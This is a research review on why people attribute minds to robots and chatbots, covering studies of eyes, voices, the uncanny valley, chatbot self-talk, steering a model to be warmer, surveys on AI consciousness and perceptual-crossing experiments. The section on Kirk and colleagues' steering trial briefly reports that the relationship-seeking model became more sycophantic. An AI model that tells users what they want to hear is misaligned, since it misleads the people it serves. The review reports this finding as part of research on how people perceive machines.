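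Another 100 adults took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words that share a response key. Someone who sorts faster when robots with eyes share a key with words such as "emotional" than with words such as "unfeeling" is scored as automatically linking eyes with feeling. Fifty-one participants were tested with words about agency and 49 with words about experience, and both groups linked eyes with more mind. Hietanen takes this as evidence that eyes have their effect at an early, preconscious stage.

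That goes a little further than the test supports, because a person can associate eyes with feeling in general and still be sure that a particular robot feels nothing. The design also cannot show whether eyes add to perceived mind or their absence reduces it, since a humanoid robot with its eyes erased may simply look damaged. The researchers tested only still images and participants from Western countries. Eyes may have other effects on a working robot. Pilacinski studied robots that people work alongside and found that adding eyes marginally increased trust but lowered performance.

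Eyes are also hard to classify as a matter of either realism or responsiveness. One explanation Dolan reports is that people assume a mind wherever they see directed attention, and eyes are the clearest sign of attention. If that is right, eyes make a robot in a still picture seem to have a mind because they suggest that it could look at someone and notice what they do. The picture can't respond to viewers, but it may lead them to expect that the robot would.

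Visual details can affect perceived mind even when they don't make a robot look more human. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed each of 253 people one picture of a human or robotic avatar with either a taser or a flower pointed at it. In half the pictures, the avatar had a burn on its face. People attributed more mind to the burned avatars, largely because they thought the avatars were in pain. Whether the avatar faced a taser or a flower made no difference to its perceived mind.

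### Voices

A voice carries words and also prosody, which is the pitch, rhythm, stress and pausing of speech. Schmitt says that designers engineer these features carefully and that a voice usually sounds human because of their combination rather than any one of them. In *The Role of AI-Based Artifacts' Voice Capabilities for Agency Attribution*, Schmitt, Zierau and colleagues (2023) argue that a natural voice leads users to think that a system can pursue goals on its own, and so hides what it can really do. They expect the strength of the effect to depend on how much the system can do alone, how uncertain the situation is and who the user is. The paper is theoretical and draws on earlier research, so it gives a reason to expect the effect but does not measure it.

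In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed each of nearly 800 people one of eight three-minute videos in which an unseen woman planned a holiday with Otto, a travel assistant. Otto was either a smart speaker with a ring of lights or Epi, a humanoid robot whose eyes and mouth lit up. It spoke with a real man's voice, an AI-generated voice, an older text-to-speech voice that was plainly artificial, or the man's voice edited to sound robotic. The script was the same in every video. Some viewers complained that the edited voice was unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

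Viewers found Otto more human-like, alive, likeable and safe with the real or AI-generated voice than with the older synthetic voice. Ratings differed little between the real and AI-generated voices. The body affected only how human-like Otto seemed, and the speaker scored slightly higher than the robot, contrary to the realism view. Neither body nor voice affected trust or perceived intelligence.

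Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that Epi's human shape raised expectations that its behaviour did not meet. Epi did not move in the videos, so it was little more than a robot-shaped speaker. Martini's threshold is only a partial explanation. If Epi's face was too mechanical to reach the threshold, it should have had no effect, yet Otto seemed less human in Epi than in a speaker with no face.

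Seeming human-like is also different from seeming to have a mind, and the better voices may have made the assistants seem only more human-like. In Haresamudram's *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens* (2025), viewers watched some of these videos, and others showing chatbots, and rated the assistants on the eighteen mental capacities from the 2007 web survey of mind perception. The chatbots, speakers and robots got similar ratings, whatever their body or voice. Viewers rated them level with adult humans on planning, communication and memory, and far below adult humans on emotion, thought and morality. A more human voice made Otto seem more like a person, but viewers did not attribute noticeably more mental capacities to it.

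This is the strongest evidence against the realism view of voice, but the videos showed only a narrow situation. An assistant that books hotels has no reason to show emotion, and Haresamudram accepts that an emotionally expressive one might score higher. In another experiment in his thesis, giving a text chatbot a voice did not make it seem more human, and viewers found a smart speaker less human-like than either version of the chatbot. He cautions that a screen recording of a chat is livelier to watch than a video of a speaker sitting on a table.

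It was the older text-to-speech voice that made Otto seem less human, so the effect of voice may shrink as such voices disappear. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can still tell AI voices from human ones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. In each of two experiments, 50 British listeners heard 80 voices read a sentence, half of them human and half AI-generated. One experiment used new AI voices, generated to match the gender and accent of the human speakers. The other used clones of those speakers, each based on about four minutes of recordings.

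Listeners rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded before they knew that any were artificial. Once they were told, they rated how real each voice sounded and sorted the voices into human and AI. The clones could sound as real as the human voices. Listeners also heard both kinds of AI voice as more dominant than the human ones, and some as more trustworthy.

Studies of faces have found that people judge some AI-generated faces to be real more often than they do photographs of real people. Lavan and colleagues tested whether AI voices would likewise sound more real than human ones, and found no such effect. The comparison may have slightly disadvantaged the human voices, because the researchers removed breaths from all the recordings and left out hesitations, which are part of how people normally sound. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a 2025 study of mindfulness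 recordings, did find that listeners were more likely to rate trained AI voices as human if the voices were not labelled as AI. Its explanation is that a calm synthetic voice suits a mindfulness exercise.

Voice clones are also hard to recognise as AI. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners identified AI voices as AI only about 60 per cent of the time. About 80 per cent of the time, they thought a clone and the person it copied were the same speaker.

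These results show that a machine's voice can pass for a person's. However, someone who takes a voice clone for a human caller is attributing a mind to a person, and may have no opinion about what software can think or feel. To find out whether a realistic voice makes a known machine seem to have more of a mind, researchers have to tell listeners that the voice is a machine's and then ask about the machine's mental capacities. Haresamudram did something close to this and found almost no effect.

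### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and start to seem eerie. He thought this feeling would disappear only when the likeness was complete, and he called the dip in liking the uncanny valley. This seems to be a problem for the realism view, because the machines that look most human should give the strongest impression of a mind, yet people may want to get away from them.

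In 2012 Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, two of the psychologists behind the 2007 survey, reversed this objection by arguing that perceived mind causes the unease. In one experiment, people watched a video of a humanoid robot filmed either from the front, showing its face, or from behind, showing its wiring. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving and attributed more experience to it, but not more agency. The difference in attributed experience statistically accounted for the difference in unease.

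A face might be unsettling for other reasons, so Gray and Wegner also ran an experiment without showing a robot. People read about a computer that could feel, one that could plan and act, or one that could do neither. The computer that could feel unnerved them most. In another experiment, people were uneasy about a man who was unable to feel.

In *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, Schein and Gray explain both results by arguing that people expect adult humans to have agency and experience, but robots to have only agency. A robot that seems to feel violates this expectation, and so does a human who seems not to. This could also explain why morphed faces become uncanny when their eyes look abnormal. Other researchers had thought such eyes were creepy in themselves, but Schein and Gray see them as a sign that the mind behind them is strange.

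On this account, the uncanny valley supports the realism view, at least for robots, because a human-like face disturbs people by making the robot seem able to feel. The account also fits the ratings of the morphed faces, which kept rising all the way to the human photograph. If there is a valley, it is in how comfortable people feel, not in how much mind they perceive. But this makes eeriness a poor measure of perceived mind, since a robot might be eerie because it seems to feel too much, and a near-perfect avatar because it seems to feel too little.

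Later work has found other reasons for unease or disappointment. People may find a robot eerie because they see no use for it. In a 2024 study by Song and Shin, described in Haresamudram's thesis, users found a more human-like chatbot eerier, trusted it less and were less willing to buy from it. In Kim and Im's experiment on banking chatbots, cited by Haresamudram and colleagues, users found a highly intelligent chatbot with no body more human-like than an equally intelligent one with a badly designed appearance. The speaker's advantage over Epi fits this pattern, so a poor imitation of a human may be worse than none. There is no obvious uncanny valley in Lavan and colleagues' results for voices, since listeners found some AI voices more trustworthy than human ones, but they weren't asked whether any voice was eerie.

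### What pictures and clips leave out

Most of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures or listening to recordings. Pictures and recordings cannot respond, so these experiments could not have detected an effect of responsiveness, even one much larger than the effect of looks. They show that realism affects perceived mind when people have little else to go on. The videos of Otto are a partial exception, because Otto answers the woman's requests. But it answers them equally well in every video, and viewers only watch.

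Defenders of the realism view can reply that real encounters also begin with a look or a few words. Lavan and colleagues note that listeners quickly form impressions of people from their voices alone. A first impression of a machine may decide whether someone starts talking to it and how they interpret what it does. For example, people might take a pause as a sign of thought if it comes from an avatar with a human face, but as a fault if it comes from a plastic speaker.

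The reply establishes that realism has an initial effect, but not that the effect lasts. Martini and colleagues say that interacting with a robot may involve a different kind of mind perception from looking at a picture of one, and they recommend adding behaviour to their model. Epi is an example of how a first impression might turn against a machine, if its face did lead viewers to expect more than it could do. Some evidence points the other way. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a study by Luo and others in which people found robots with voices to be more human-like than voice-only assistants, the reverse of their own result. They suggest that direct interaction and watching a video may produce different judgements. Only experiments that vary appearance and behaviour together can show whether the effect of looks lasts once a machine starts to respond.

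The machines in these studies are also dated. EDDIE and S2 are research robots from before 2016, and Martini and colleagues used only pictures of them. Otto's least human voice came with an Apple operating system released in 2021. Haresamudram scripted and simulated Otto's conversations because the technology available when he designed his studies could not give him natural language, a personality and a human-like voice. By May 2025 Schmitt could describe spoken conversations with ChatGPT as eerily lifelike. The voice clones that passed for human in Lavan and colleagues' experiments date from 2024, and speech synthesis has improved since.

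Human-like features and responsiveness often occurred separately in older systems. An assistant with a flat voice could still respond to what its user said, and a robot with a carefully made face might respond to nothing. A current voice assistant has a near-human voice and also gives relevant answers, so someone who feels understood after talking to it cannot tell whether the voice or the answers caused that feeling.

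## The view that words and prior beliefs do

A typed conversation with a chatbot has no voice or face, yet people sometimes come away thinking that the program understands them or even feels something. On the third view, this happens because the chatbot says things that people normally hear only from someone with a mind, and because people interpret those things according to what they already think the chatbot is.

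Words and prior beliefs can suggest different conclusions. If a chatbot says that a question made it nervous, someone with no opinion about AI may think it has feelings, while someone who is sure that software can't feel may take the statement as imitation. Weizenbaum's account of ELIZA relies on prior beliefs, specifically patients' assumption that a therapist has reasons for asking simple questions.

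Words could matter so much because people learn what others feel largely from what they say about it. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that scientists also prefer such reports when they study conscious perception in humans. But language models learn to imitate human writing, including what people write about their feelings, and developers then train them further in how to answer. Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks this further training explains most of what the models now say about their own consciousness. Google's Gemini 3 Flash said no when asked in March 2026 whether it was conscious, though it used the word "I" to deny having a self. If the third view is right, developers' choices about this training affect how much mind people perceive in a chatbot.

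### What an AI says about itself

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, studied which features of AI-written text make the AI seem conscious. They held 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and picked out 99 passages. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, and the study used the median score for each feature. 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the text, read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, also from 1 to 5.

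For each reader, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts the 99 ratings from the eight feature scores:

rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

Here x₁ to x₈ are a passage's feature scores, and each weight b is how much that reader's rating changes when one feature score rises by a point and the others stay the same. The equation predicted the ratings reliably for 82 of the 123 readers, and the table gives the results for those 82. The researchers also sorted them into seven groups with similar weights.

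| Feature | What the researchers looked for in the passage | Link with perceived consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The AI treats itself as a distinct entity and examines its internal states | Reliably higher for 39 readers |
| Emotionality | The AI expresses feelings of its own | Reliably higher for 35 readers |
| Knowledge | Extensive information and common sense | Reliably lower for 39 readers |
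| Empathy | The AI grasps what others think and feel | Neutral |
| Fluency | Metaphor, humour and casual speech | Higher in one group, lower in another |
| Unexpectedness | Surprising connections between ideas | Much higher in one group |
| Subjective expressiveness | Distinct opinions of its own | Much higher in one group |
| Logical reasoning | Supporting arguments and analysis | Not a defining feature of any group |

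Kang's readers did not find the AI more conscious when it understood somebody else's feelings, but many did when it expressed its own. This contrast between empathy and emotionality fits the distinction between agency, which includes recognising emotions, and experience, which includes having them.

Timing and looks cannot explain these differences, because the readers saw only written passages and the AI never replied to them. Someone who thinks responsiveness is the cause could still say that some passages were better answers to whatever the researchers had typed. But if so, empathy, which is a response to the other person, should have raised the ratings.

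The results for self-reflection and emotionality are less surprising than they look, because the researchers defined both traits in terms close to consciousness. They scored emotionality partly by whether the AI seemed to have subjective feelings, then asked readers whether it seemed to have subjective experience. The questions are so similar that the two groups' answers should largely agree. The result for knowledge is more informative, because a conscious being can also know a great deal. A chatbot that delivers facts may seem competent but seem to have less of a mind.

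Kang and colleagues also did not rewrite any passage to add or remove a feature. Passages in which the AI reflects on itself probably differ from the others in topic and tone too, and the equation can adjust only for the eight features the researchers scored. An experiment that changes only how a chatbot talks would be better evidence.

### Changing how a chatbot talks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran an experiment of this kind with 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how "relationship-seeking" the model was. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have lived through things and showed an interest in the user as a friend might, while the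 least was cold and formal.

They did this by steering, which changes a model's internal activity instead of giving it written instructions. They trained a vector v, a list of numbers representing relationship-seeking talk, and added λv to the activity at one layer of the model. The multiplier λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and positive values made the model warmer. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its assigned manner, though they often could when the manner came from instructions.

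After the month, participants answered questions on scales from 0 to 100. Those who had used a relationship-seeking model rated how conscious AI assistants seemed 11 points higher on average than those who had used a relationship-avoiding one. They also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious and can feel, though most participants still thought that it wasn't. How conscious AI seemed to people correlated only weakly with their beliefs about whether it is (r = 0.28 to 0.30). Here too, people's impressions differed from their stated beliefs, and the way the chatbot talked affected the impressions more.

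Participants found the two kinds of model equally helpful, so competence cannot explain the effect. Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal problems or UK policy. Memory, which makes the model's replies depend more on what the user has said, raised the impression of consciousness by 4.5 points, and discussing personal problems instead of policy raised it by 5.4. The way the chatbot talked had more than twice the effect of either. This doesn't mean that words matter more than responsiveness in general, because even the chatbot without a memory answered whatever the person had just typed.

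The steering also changed more than the chatbot's words. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher on how much it remembered about them. In separate tests, steering towards relationship-seeking made the model more sycophantic, or readier to agree with the user. A chatbot that adjusts its opinions to the user's is more responsive in content, so the first view may explain some of the 11 points.

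### How many people think that chatbots are conscious

In the best-known survey on the subject, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT could be conscious or have other mental states, such as plans and emotions, and how often they used it. According to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more were more likely to do so. Colombatto credits language, arguing that a conversation alone can make people think something so unlike them has a mind.

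The two-thirds include everyone who did not rule consciousness out. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 on the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers. This is compatible with the two-thirds figure, because a person who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance has not ruled it out. The public's average was higher, at 16 per cent, because a minority gave much larger estimates. Comșa reports that when another survey asked for a judgement instead of a probability, about 20 per cent of US adults said that sentient AI already existed.

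All of these figures depend on what people mean by their answers. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that researchers too readily treat such answers as beliefs, since someone can say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. Researchers could also miss attributions of consciousness, because a person who says that a chatbot "cares" has implied that it is conscious, even if they would say no when asked directly.

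A later survey by Kang and colleagues also found a link with frequency of use. They ended it by asking how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. People who used chatbots more often gave higher answers (a correlation of 0.31), and so did people who knew more about language models (0.34). The second result is the opposite of what one might expect if people attributed minds to machines out of ignorance.

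The kind of chatbot also matters. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, rated how sentient their chatbot was. The average was 2.14 for ChatGPT and 5.43 for Replika, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Both programs reply to what the user types, so responsiveness alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A defender of the third view would point to how Replika talks and how its makers present it. But people choose which app to use, and those ready to see a friend in a program may prefer Replika for that reason.

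### Telling people what a machine is

Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, told some of their 99 student participants that a robot had artificial intelligence and acted on its own, and told the others that a person in another room controlled it. Each participant then watched a video of the robot chatting with a student. The robot was either Nao, a humanoid less than two feet tall, or PeopleBot, a five-foot machine with a much less human shape. The script and voice were the same in every video.

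Crowell and colleagues expected students to see more human qualities in the humanoid robot, Nao, than in PeopleBot, and more in a robot that acted on its own than in one with a human controller. They found the opposite in both cases. Students ranked human-like traits such as "thoughtful" and "jealous" as fitting PeopleBot better than Nao, and more of them accepted social adjectives, from "friendly" to "rude", for the robot with a human controller. The researchers suggest that Nao may have looked like a toy, and that students who knew of a controller may have been describing that person.

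If the second explanation is right, belief led the students to see a person's mind behind the robot, not a mind in it. That would not support the idea that people see more mind in a machine because they believe it decides for itself. But the effect of belief was modest, and the students were judging personality traits in a video. They might answer differently about mental capacities, or about a robot that was talking to them.

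Momen, Hugenberg and Wiese (2024), in *Social perception of robots is shaped by beliefs about their minds*, used a less direct measure. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise, and the effect is smaller for other objects. A smaller effect for a face therefore suggests that people are processing it less as a face. The researchers showed participants photographs of real men, randomly labelled half of them as androids, and claimed to be working with a designer of lifelike robots. Participants studied twenty faces with one label for 3.5 seconds each, then tried to pick them out from twenty new ones, with half of all the faces upside down. They then repeated the task with faces that had the other label.

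When people thought the men in the photographs were human, recognition scores, on which zero means guessing, fell from 1.12 for upright faces to 0.42 for inverted ones. When people thought the men were androids, the scores fell only from 0.99 to 0.63. The photographs differed only in their labels, so the smaller drop came from what people believed. Inversion still made the supposed androids harder to recognise, which shows that a human face has some effect whatever people believe about it.

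These scores come from only 90 of the 233 participants. Momen and colleagues removed 44 for recognising faces no better than chance and 99 for not believing the story about the robot designer. With those 99 included, the difference between the labels was no longer reliable. This is to be expected if the effect depends on belief, but it also means the finding rests on a small part of the sample that believed the story. The task measures how people process a face, and Momen and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the androids could think or feel.

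In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, participants read about each robot and then rated its neutral face. They saw a more negative expression if they had read that the robot reported children to the secret police, and a more positive one if they had read that it taught social skills to people with autism. They evidently read intentions from the description into the face. *Beyond human-likeness* (2024) suggests that what people know about a robot may influence them at least as much as how it looks, but adds that nobody has yet tested this directly.

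### Two readings of frequent use

Frequent ChatGPT users' higher ratings fit both views equally well. People who use ChatGPT more read more of what it writes, which would support Colombatto's emphasis on language. They also spend more time with something that answers every message, usually within seconds and on the point they raised. On the first view, that is the kind of experience that made infants treat a faceless robot as a social partner.

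Causation could also run the other way, if people who already suspect that AI has a mind enjoy talking to it more. Some evidence suggests that attitudes come first. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The more Replika users wanted company and support on the first day, before they knew their task, the more human qualities they later attributed to the chatbot (a correlation of 0.40). Those who had already credited AI with more agency also attributed more human qualities to it. Loneliness made no difference. Chatting cannot have caused attitudes measured beforehand, but some people may simply give high answers to all questions about AI.

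The word-game players also attributed mental states to their games. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the players may have treated the game as an opponent. Wordle, one of the three games, colours the letters of each guess to show how close it is, but it has no face and produces no text about itself. A supporter of the first view could attribute the players' answers to responsiveness, though people may also answer such a questionnaire half playfully.

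Kirk and colleagues come closest to separating the two readings. Participants in the month-long trial used equally responsive chatbots on the same schedule, so exposure cannot explain why the warmer ones made AI seem more conscious. The trial does not show whether daily use of a coldly formal chatbot also raises perceived mind, as the responsiveness reading predicts. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one session, and the chatbot's manner made no reliable difference to their beliefs about AI consciousness about a month later. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of them, and they asked about consciousness only at the end, so they could not measure how anyone's view had changed.

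A study could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to chat either once or every weekday for a month, with either a warm chatbot that talks about its feelings or a plain one that never mentions itself. Everyone would rate the AI's mental capacities before and after. If responsiveness explains the correlation, frequent users of the plain chatbot should attribute more mind to it afterward than people who used it once. If the chatbot's words explain it, frequent use should make a difference mainly with the warm chatbot.

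The study would also need a yoked control group, whose members read the same words without being answered. Each would read another participant's conversations, message by message and at the original pace. The chatbot's replies would still make sense, because the reader would see the messages that prompted them, but nothing the reader did would affect them. If the words explain perceived mind, readers of the warm chatbot's conversations should attribute about as much mind to it as the people who had them, whereas if responsiveness explains it, readers should attribute less. Reading about a stranger's problems may be duller than discussing one's own, so the researchers would have to match the two groups by topic, which is easy if participants choose topics from a list, as in Kirk's trials.

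The researchers could also test belief in the same study by telling half of each group that the chatbot only predicts likely words and the other half that scientists disagree about whether such systems can feel. If prior belief matters most, what participants are told should change the ratings more than the month of use or the chatbot's manner does.

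## Can people tell from timing alone that someone is there?

A chatbot's words alone can suggest a mind, so chatbot studies have trouble showing what responsiveness adds. Some experimenters have therefore removed words, looks and voice, or kept them constant, so that the only clue to another person is when the participant and the other person touch, how the other person moves, or when they press a button. The participants are adults, who, unlike infants, can say afterwards whether they think somebody was there.

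### From sensing objects to sensing people

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that perceiving something depends on knowing how sensations would change with movement. They called these regular links between movement and sensation sensorimotor contingencies. When a person looking at a cup turns their eyes, the cup's image slides across the retina, and when they shut their eyes, it disappears. Shutting the eyes doesn't change a sound, but turning the head changes how loud it is in each ear. On this theory, people see the cup because they have a practical grasp of these regularities.

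A person who can move needs very little sensation to perceive where something is. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes a device that connects a single light sensor to a single stimulator on the skin. At any moment, a blindfolded user feels either a touch or nothing, which isn't enough to locate a lamp, but the user can locate it by moving the sensor and noticing when the touch starts and stops.

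*The Feeling Is Mutual* (Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to other people. A cup looks different as one moves, but it does not respond. When someone squeezes a friend's hand in the dark and the friend squeezes back, each can sense how the other's movements depend on their own. Perceiving a person as a person therefore takes skill from both, and if one does not respond, the other's experience is more like perceiving an object. *A Minimal Turing Test* (Barone, Bedia and Gomila, 2020) adds that the two reactions must come close together in time for people to experience them as an interaction.

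O'Regan and Noë's theory explains perception, not the attribution of minds. A driver feels the car respond to the steering wheel but doesn't conclude that the car has intentions. Experiments on social contact can show whether people notice that a partner responds to them, but most did not test whether noticing this leads people to attribute plans or feelings to the partner.

### Two people on an invisible line

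In 2009 Malika Auvray, Lenay and Stewart published the experiment on which most later ones build, known as perceptual crossing. Ten pairs of blindfolded people took part. Each person sat in a separate room with one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a small pad of pins. The mouse moved a point left or right along an invisible line 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the point passed over something, the pins rose against the finger. Participants could meet three things, all of which had the same width and produced the same touch:

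- The partner's point. When the two points met, both people felt a touch.
- A shadow, which stayed 50 pixels to the right of the partner's point and copied all its movements. A person who met the shadow felt a touch, but the partner felt nothing.
- A fixed object.

Participants knew that they might meet a moving object, but not that it copied their partner's movements. They had to click whenever they judged that they had met the partner. The copying object, or shadow, is a kind of yoked control.

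| | Partner | Shadow | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of all clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of clicks divided by share of touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Per touch, people were about as likely to click on the shadow as on their partner, and they reliably rejected only the fixed object. Two-thirds of their clicks were correct, but they also touched the partner more than three times as often as the shadow. In the last row, a value of 1 means that people clicked on an object in proportion to how often they touched it. The partner and the shadow are both above 1, and the partner's value is no higher than the shadow's.

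People met their partner so often because most of them turned back when they felt a touch, to find out what they had passed. If Ann's point crosses Ben's, both feel a touch and turn back, so they meet repeatedly. Lenay and Stewart compare the result to a dance. If Ann crosses Ben's shadow instead, she turns back, but Ben has felt nothing and carries on, taking the shadow with him. Responsiveness keeps the two people together even if neither notices it.

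Lenay and Stewart explain the clicks by what a person felt in the previous two seconds. People seldom clicked after only a few touches, or after many touches from something that stayed in one place. They often clicked after many touches from something whose position they could not pin down. That is usually the partner, but it can also be the partner's shadow. If Ben happens to move back and forth over an object 50 pixels away from Ann, his shadow moves back and forth over her, and she is likely to click on it.

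Psychologists disagree about what this shows, and *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* (Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues, 2016) describes two interpretations. Interactionists, including Lenay, emphasise that the pair succeeded although neither person could pick out the other, so the exchange itself explains much of their success. Individualists reply that each person still had to make a judgement. People also clicked on the shadow, when no exchange was taking place, so on this interpretation the exchange only gave them more touches to judge.

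On either interpretation, people were recognising something that moved unpredictably and kept coming back. Responsiveness usually produces that pattern in this task, but a program might also produce it with little more than a rule to turn back after each touch, if its movements were irregular enough.

People did better when each object had its own sound. Lenay and Stewart assigned a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell to the partner, the moving object and the fixed object, changing the assignment each session, and asked twenty people to say which was which after two minutes. In the last session, 85 per cent identified the partner's sound, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had identified the fixed object and guessed between the other two. The moving object in that session replayed the partner's earlier movements, so people could tell a live partner from a recorded one.

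A distinctive sound lets a person combine evidence from many encounters, which identical touches do not. Deschamps and colleagues object that the experimenters added the sound from outside the interaction, so it cannot show that the interaction alone produces recognition. But in ordinary life other people seldom feel exactly like everything else around them, and Lenay and Stewart call the original experiment's use of identical touches particularly unrealistic.

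### Live partners and replayed ones

Barone and colleagues made the replay harder to detect. Seventy psychology students, most of them in groups of six, sat in separate cubicles and moved a mouse along an 800-pixel looped line. They heard a sound whenever they crossed another agent. After each thirty-second round, they said whether the agent was a person or a machine, and the computer told them whether they were right.

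In some rounds the agent was a student in another cubicle, chosen afresh each time. In others it was a program that swung back and forth once every two seconds. In the rest it was a replay of a person's movements from an earlier session, in which that person and a partner had each correctly judged the other to be human. The correct answer for the replay was "machine". Students heard only the sounds in the first and last blocks of rounds, but in the middle block they could also see the line and both agents moving on it.

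A second study with 48 students left out the swinging program, so every round had either a live partner or a replay. Students now rated how sure they were that the partner was live or recorded, and got no feedback.

| Percentage of rounds | Sound only | Sound and sight | Sound only again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: called the live partner a person | 59 | 70 | 56 |
| Study 1: called the replay a person | 68 | 72 | 60 |
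| Study 1: called the swinging program a person | 34 | 5 | 30 |
| Study 2: recognised the live partner as live | 50 | 73 | 47 |
| Study 2: recognised the replay as a replay | 49 | 53 | 49 |

In the first study, students called the replay a person at least as often as they did the live partner, even when they could see it. When the researchers asked how they had decided, only 11 per cent of the answers relied solely on reciprocity, such as going up to the other agent and waiting to see whether it came back, and another 16 per cent mentioned reciprocity among other things. The remaining 73 per cent relied on the pattern of sounds, the number of crossings or the speed of movement. Students seem to have assumed that regular movement came from a machine and irregular movement from a person.

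The question may have encouraged that rule, because students who could choose only "person" or "machine" had no obvious reason to look for a third kind of agent. Barone and colleagues accept that calling the replay a person was right in a sense, because a person had made the movements. But students learned from feedback that they were wrong in most of the replay rounds, and they did not reliably improve.

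Asking whether the partner was live or recorded changed what students looked for. In the second study, 65 per cent of their answers about method were based on reciprocity. With sound alone, they still did no better than guessing. When they could see the movements, they recognised 73 per cent of live partners but only 53 per cent of replays, which is not reliably better than chance. They did better in the third or so of rounds where they said they were completely sure. In those rounds, when they could see the movements, they recognised 80 per cent of live partners and 63 per cent of replays, though the result for replays only just reached statistical significance.

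Students who looked for responses could still mistake a replay for a live partner because their own behaviour supplied half of the exchange. The person in the recording had moved back and forth around somebody else's position, so a student who turned back after each sound would keep meeting the recording and hear the quick bursts of sound that a real encounter produces. By sound alone, it is hard to tell whether the student is responding to the recording or the recording is responding to the student. Sight helps because the student can watch whether the other agent changes direction when they do.

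Barone and colleagues conclude that people detect an interaction from reactions within about half a second. Their evidence for that figure is weak, because how closely the two agents' movements matched did not predict whether students in the second study answered correctly. An earlier experiment they describe gives it more support. Participants could not consciously tell a live partner from a shadow, but their chance of meeting each one again within half a second of the last meeting differed.

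Practice may help some people. In another experiment that Barone and colleagues describe, ten pairs moved their fingers on a touchscreen and tried to distinguish a live partner from a recording. Four pairs learned to do it by taking turns and signalling to each other, but only after tens of trials.

### When both people try to be found

Unlike the original crossing experiment, a version published in 2014 asked partners to help each other. Kojima, Froese and colleagues (2017) reanalysed its data in *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception*. Seventeen pairs played as teams, and players could click only once in each one-minute trial. This time, players were more likely to click after touching their partner than after touching the shadow or the fixed object. People can therefore tell a responsive partner from an unresponsive copy by touch alone, at least when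 the partner is trying to be recognised. The one-click limit may also have helped by giving players a reason to wait until they were confident.

After each trial in which they clicked, players rated how clearly they had experienced the other's presence, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). Kojima and colleagues compared these ratings with how much the players had taken turns in the ten seconds before the click:

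turn-taking = 4 × C₁ × C₂ / T²

Here T is the length of the period, C₁ is the time when only the first player was moving, and C₂ is the time when only the second was. If each moves alone for half the period, the score is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. If one player does all the moving, it is 0. The average score was 0.15 before clicks that players rated as ambiguous experiences, 0.18 for almost clear ones and 0.23 for clear ones.

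Kojima and colleagues also estimated how much each player's movements affected the touch the clicker felt. In the last second before a clear or almost clear experience of the partner's presence, the partner's movements had more influence than the clicker's own. So people tended to feel that someone was there just after their partner had been touching them. Players often paused to click, which would reduce their influence, but the researchers argue that a pause alone cannot explain the partner's increased influence. After the clearest experiences, the clicker became the more active of the two.

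Froese and colleagues repeated the cooperative experiment with ten new pairs and found that the feeling of presence depended on whether both players clicked correctly. Players rated 44 per cent of their experiences as clear when both clicked on each other, 20 per cent when they clicked on the partner but the partner clicked wrongly or not at all, and 16 per cent when they clicked on the wrong object. In a statistical model of the ratings, both players being right also had a clear effect, but a player's own correctness alone had no reliable effect.

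Froese and colleagues take this as evidence that social experience depends on the interaction and not only on what happens in one person's head. They also suggest, more tentatively, that the two players may share a single experience, partly because players who recognised each other tended to click within a few seconds of one another. A less radical explanation is that some trials had a longer or livelier exchange, which gave both players a clearer signal and made both more likely to be right. Kojima's turn-taking scores would fit that explanation just as well.

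The players' feeling of presence also grew clearer, on average, over about the first five trials, but Froese and colleagues found no compelling evidence that players got better at clicking correctly. If this holds up in larger samples, people can become more convinced that someone is there without getting better at detecting them.

### Robots that react at human speed

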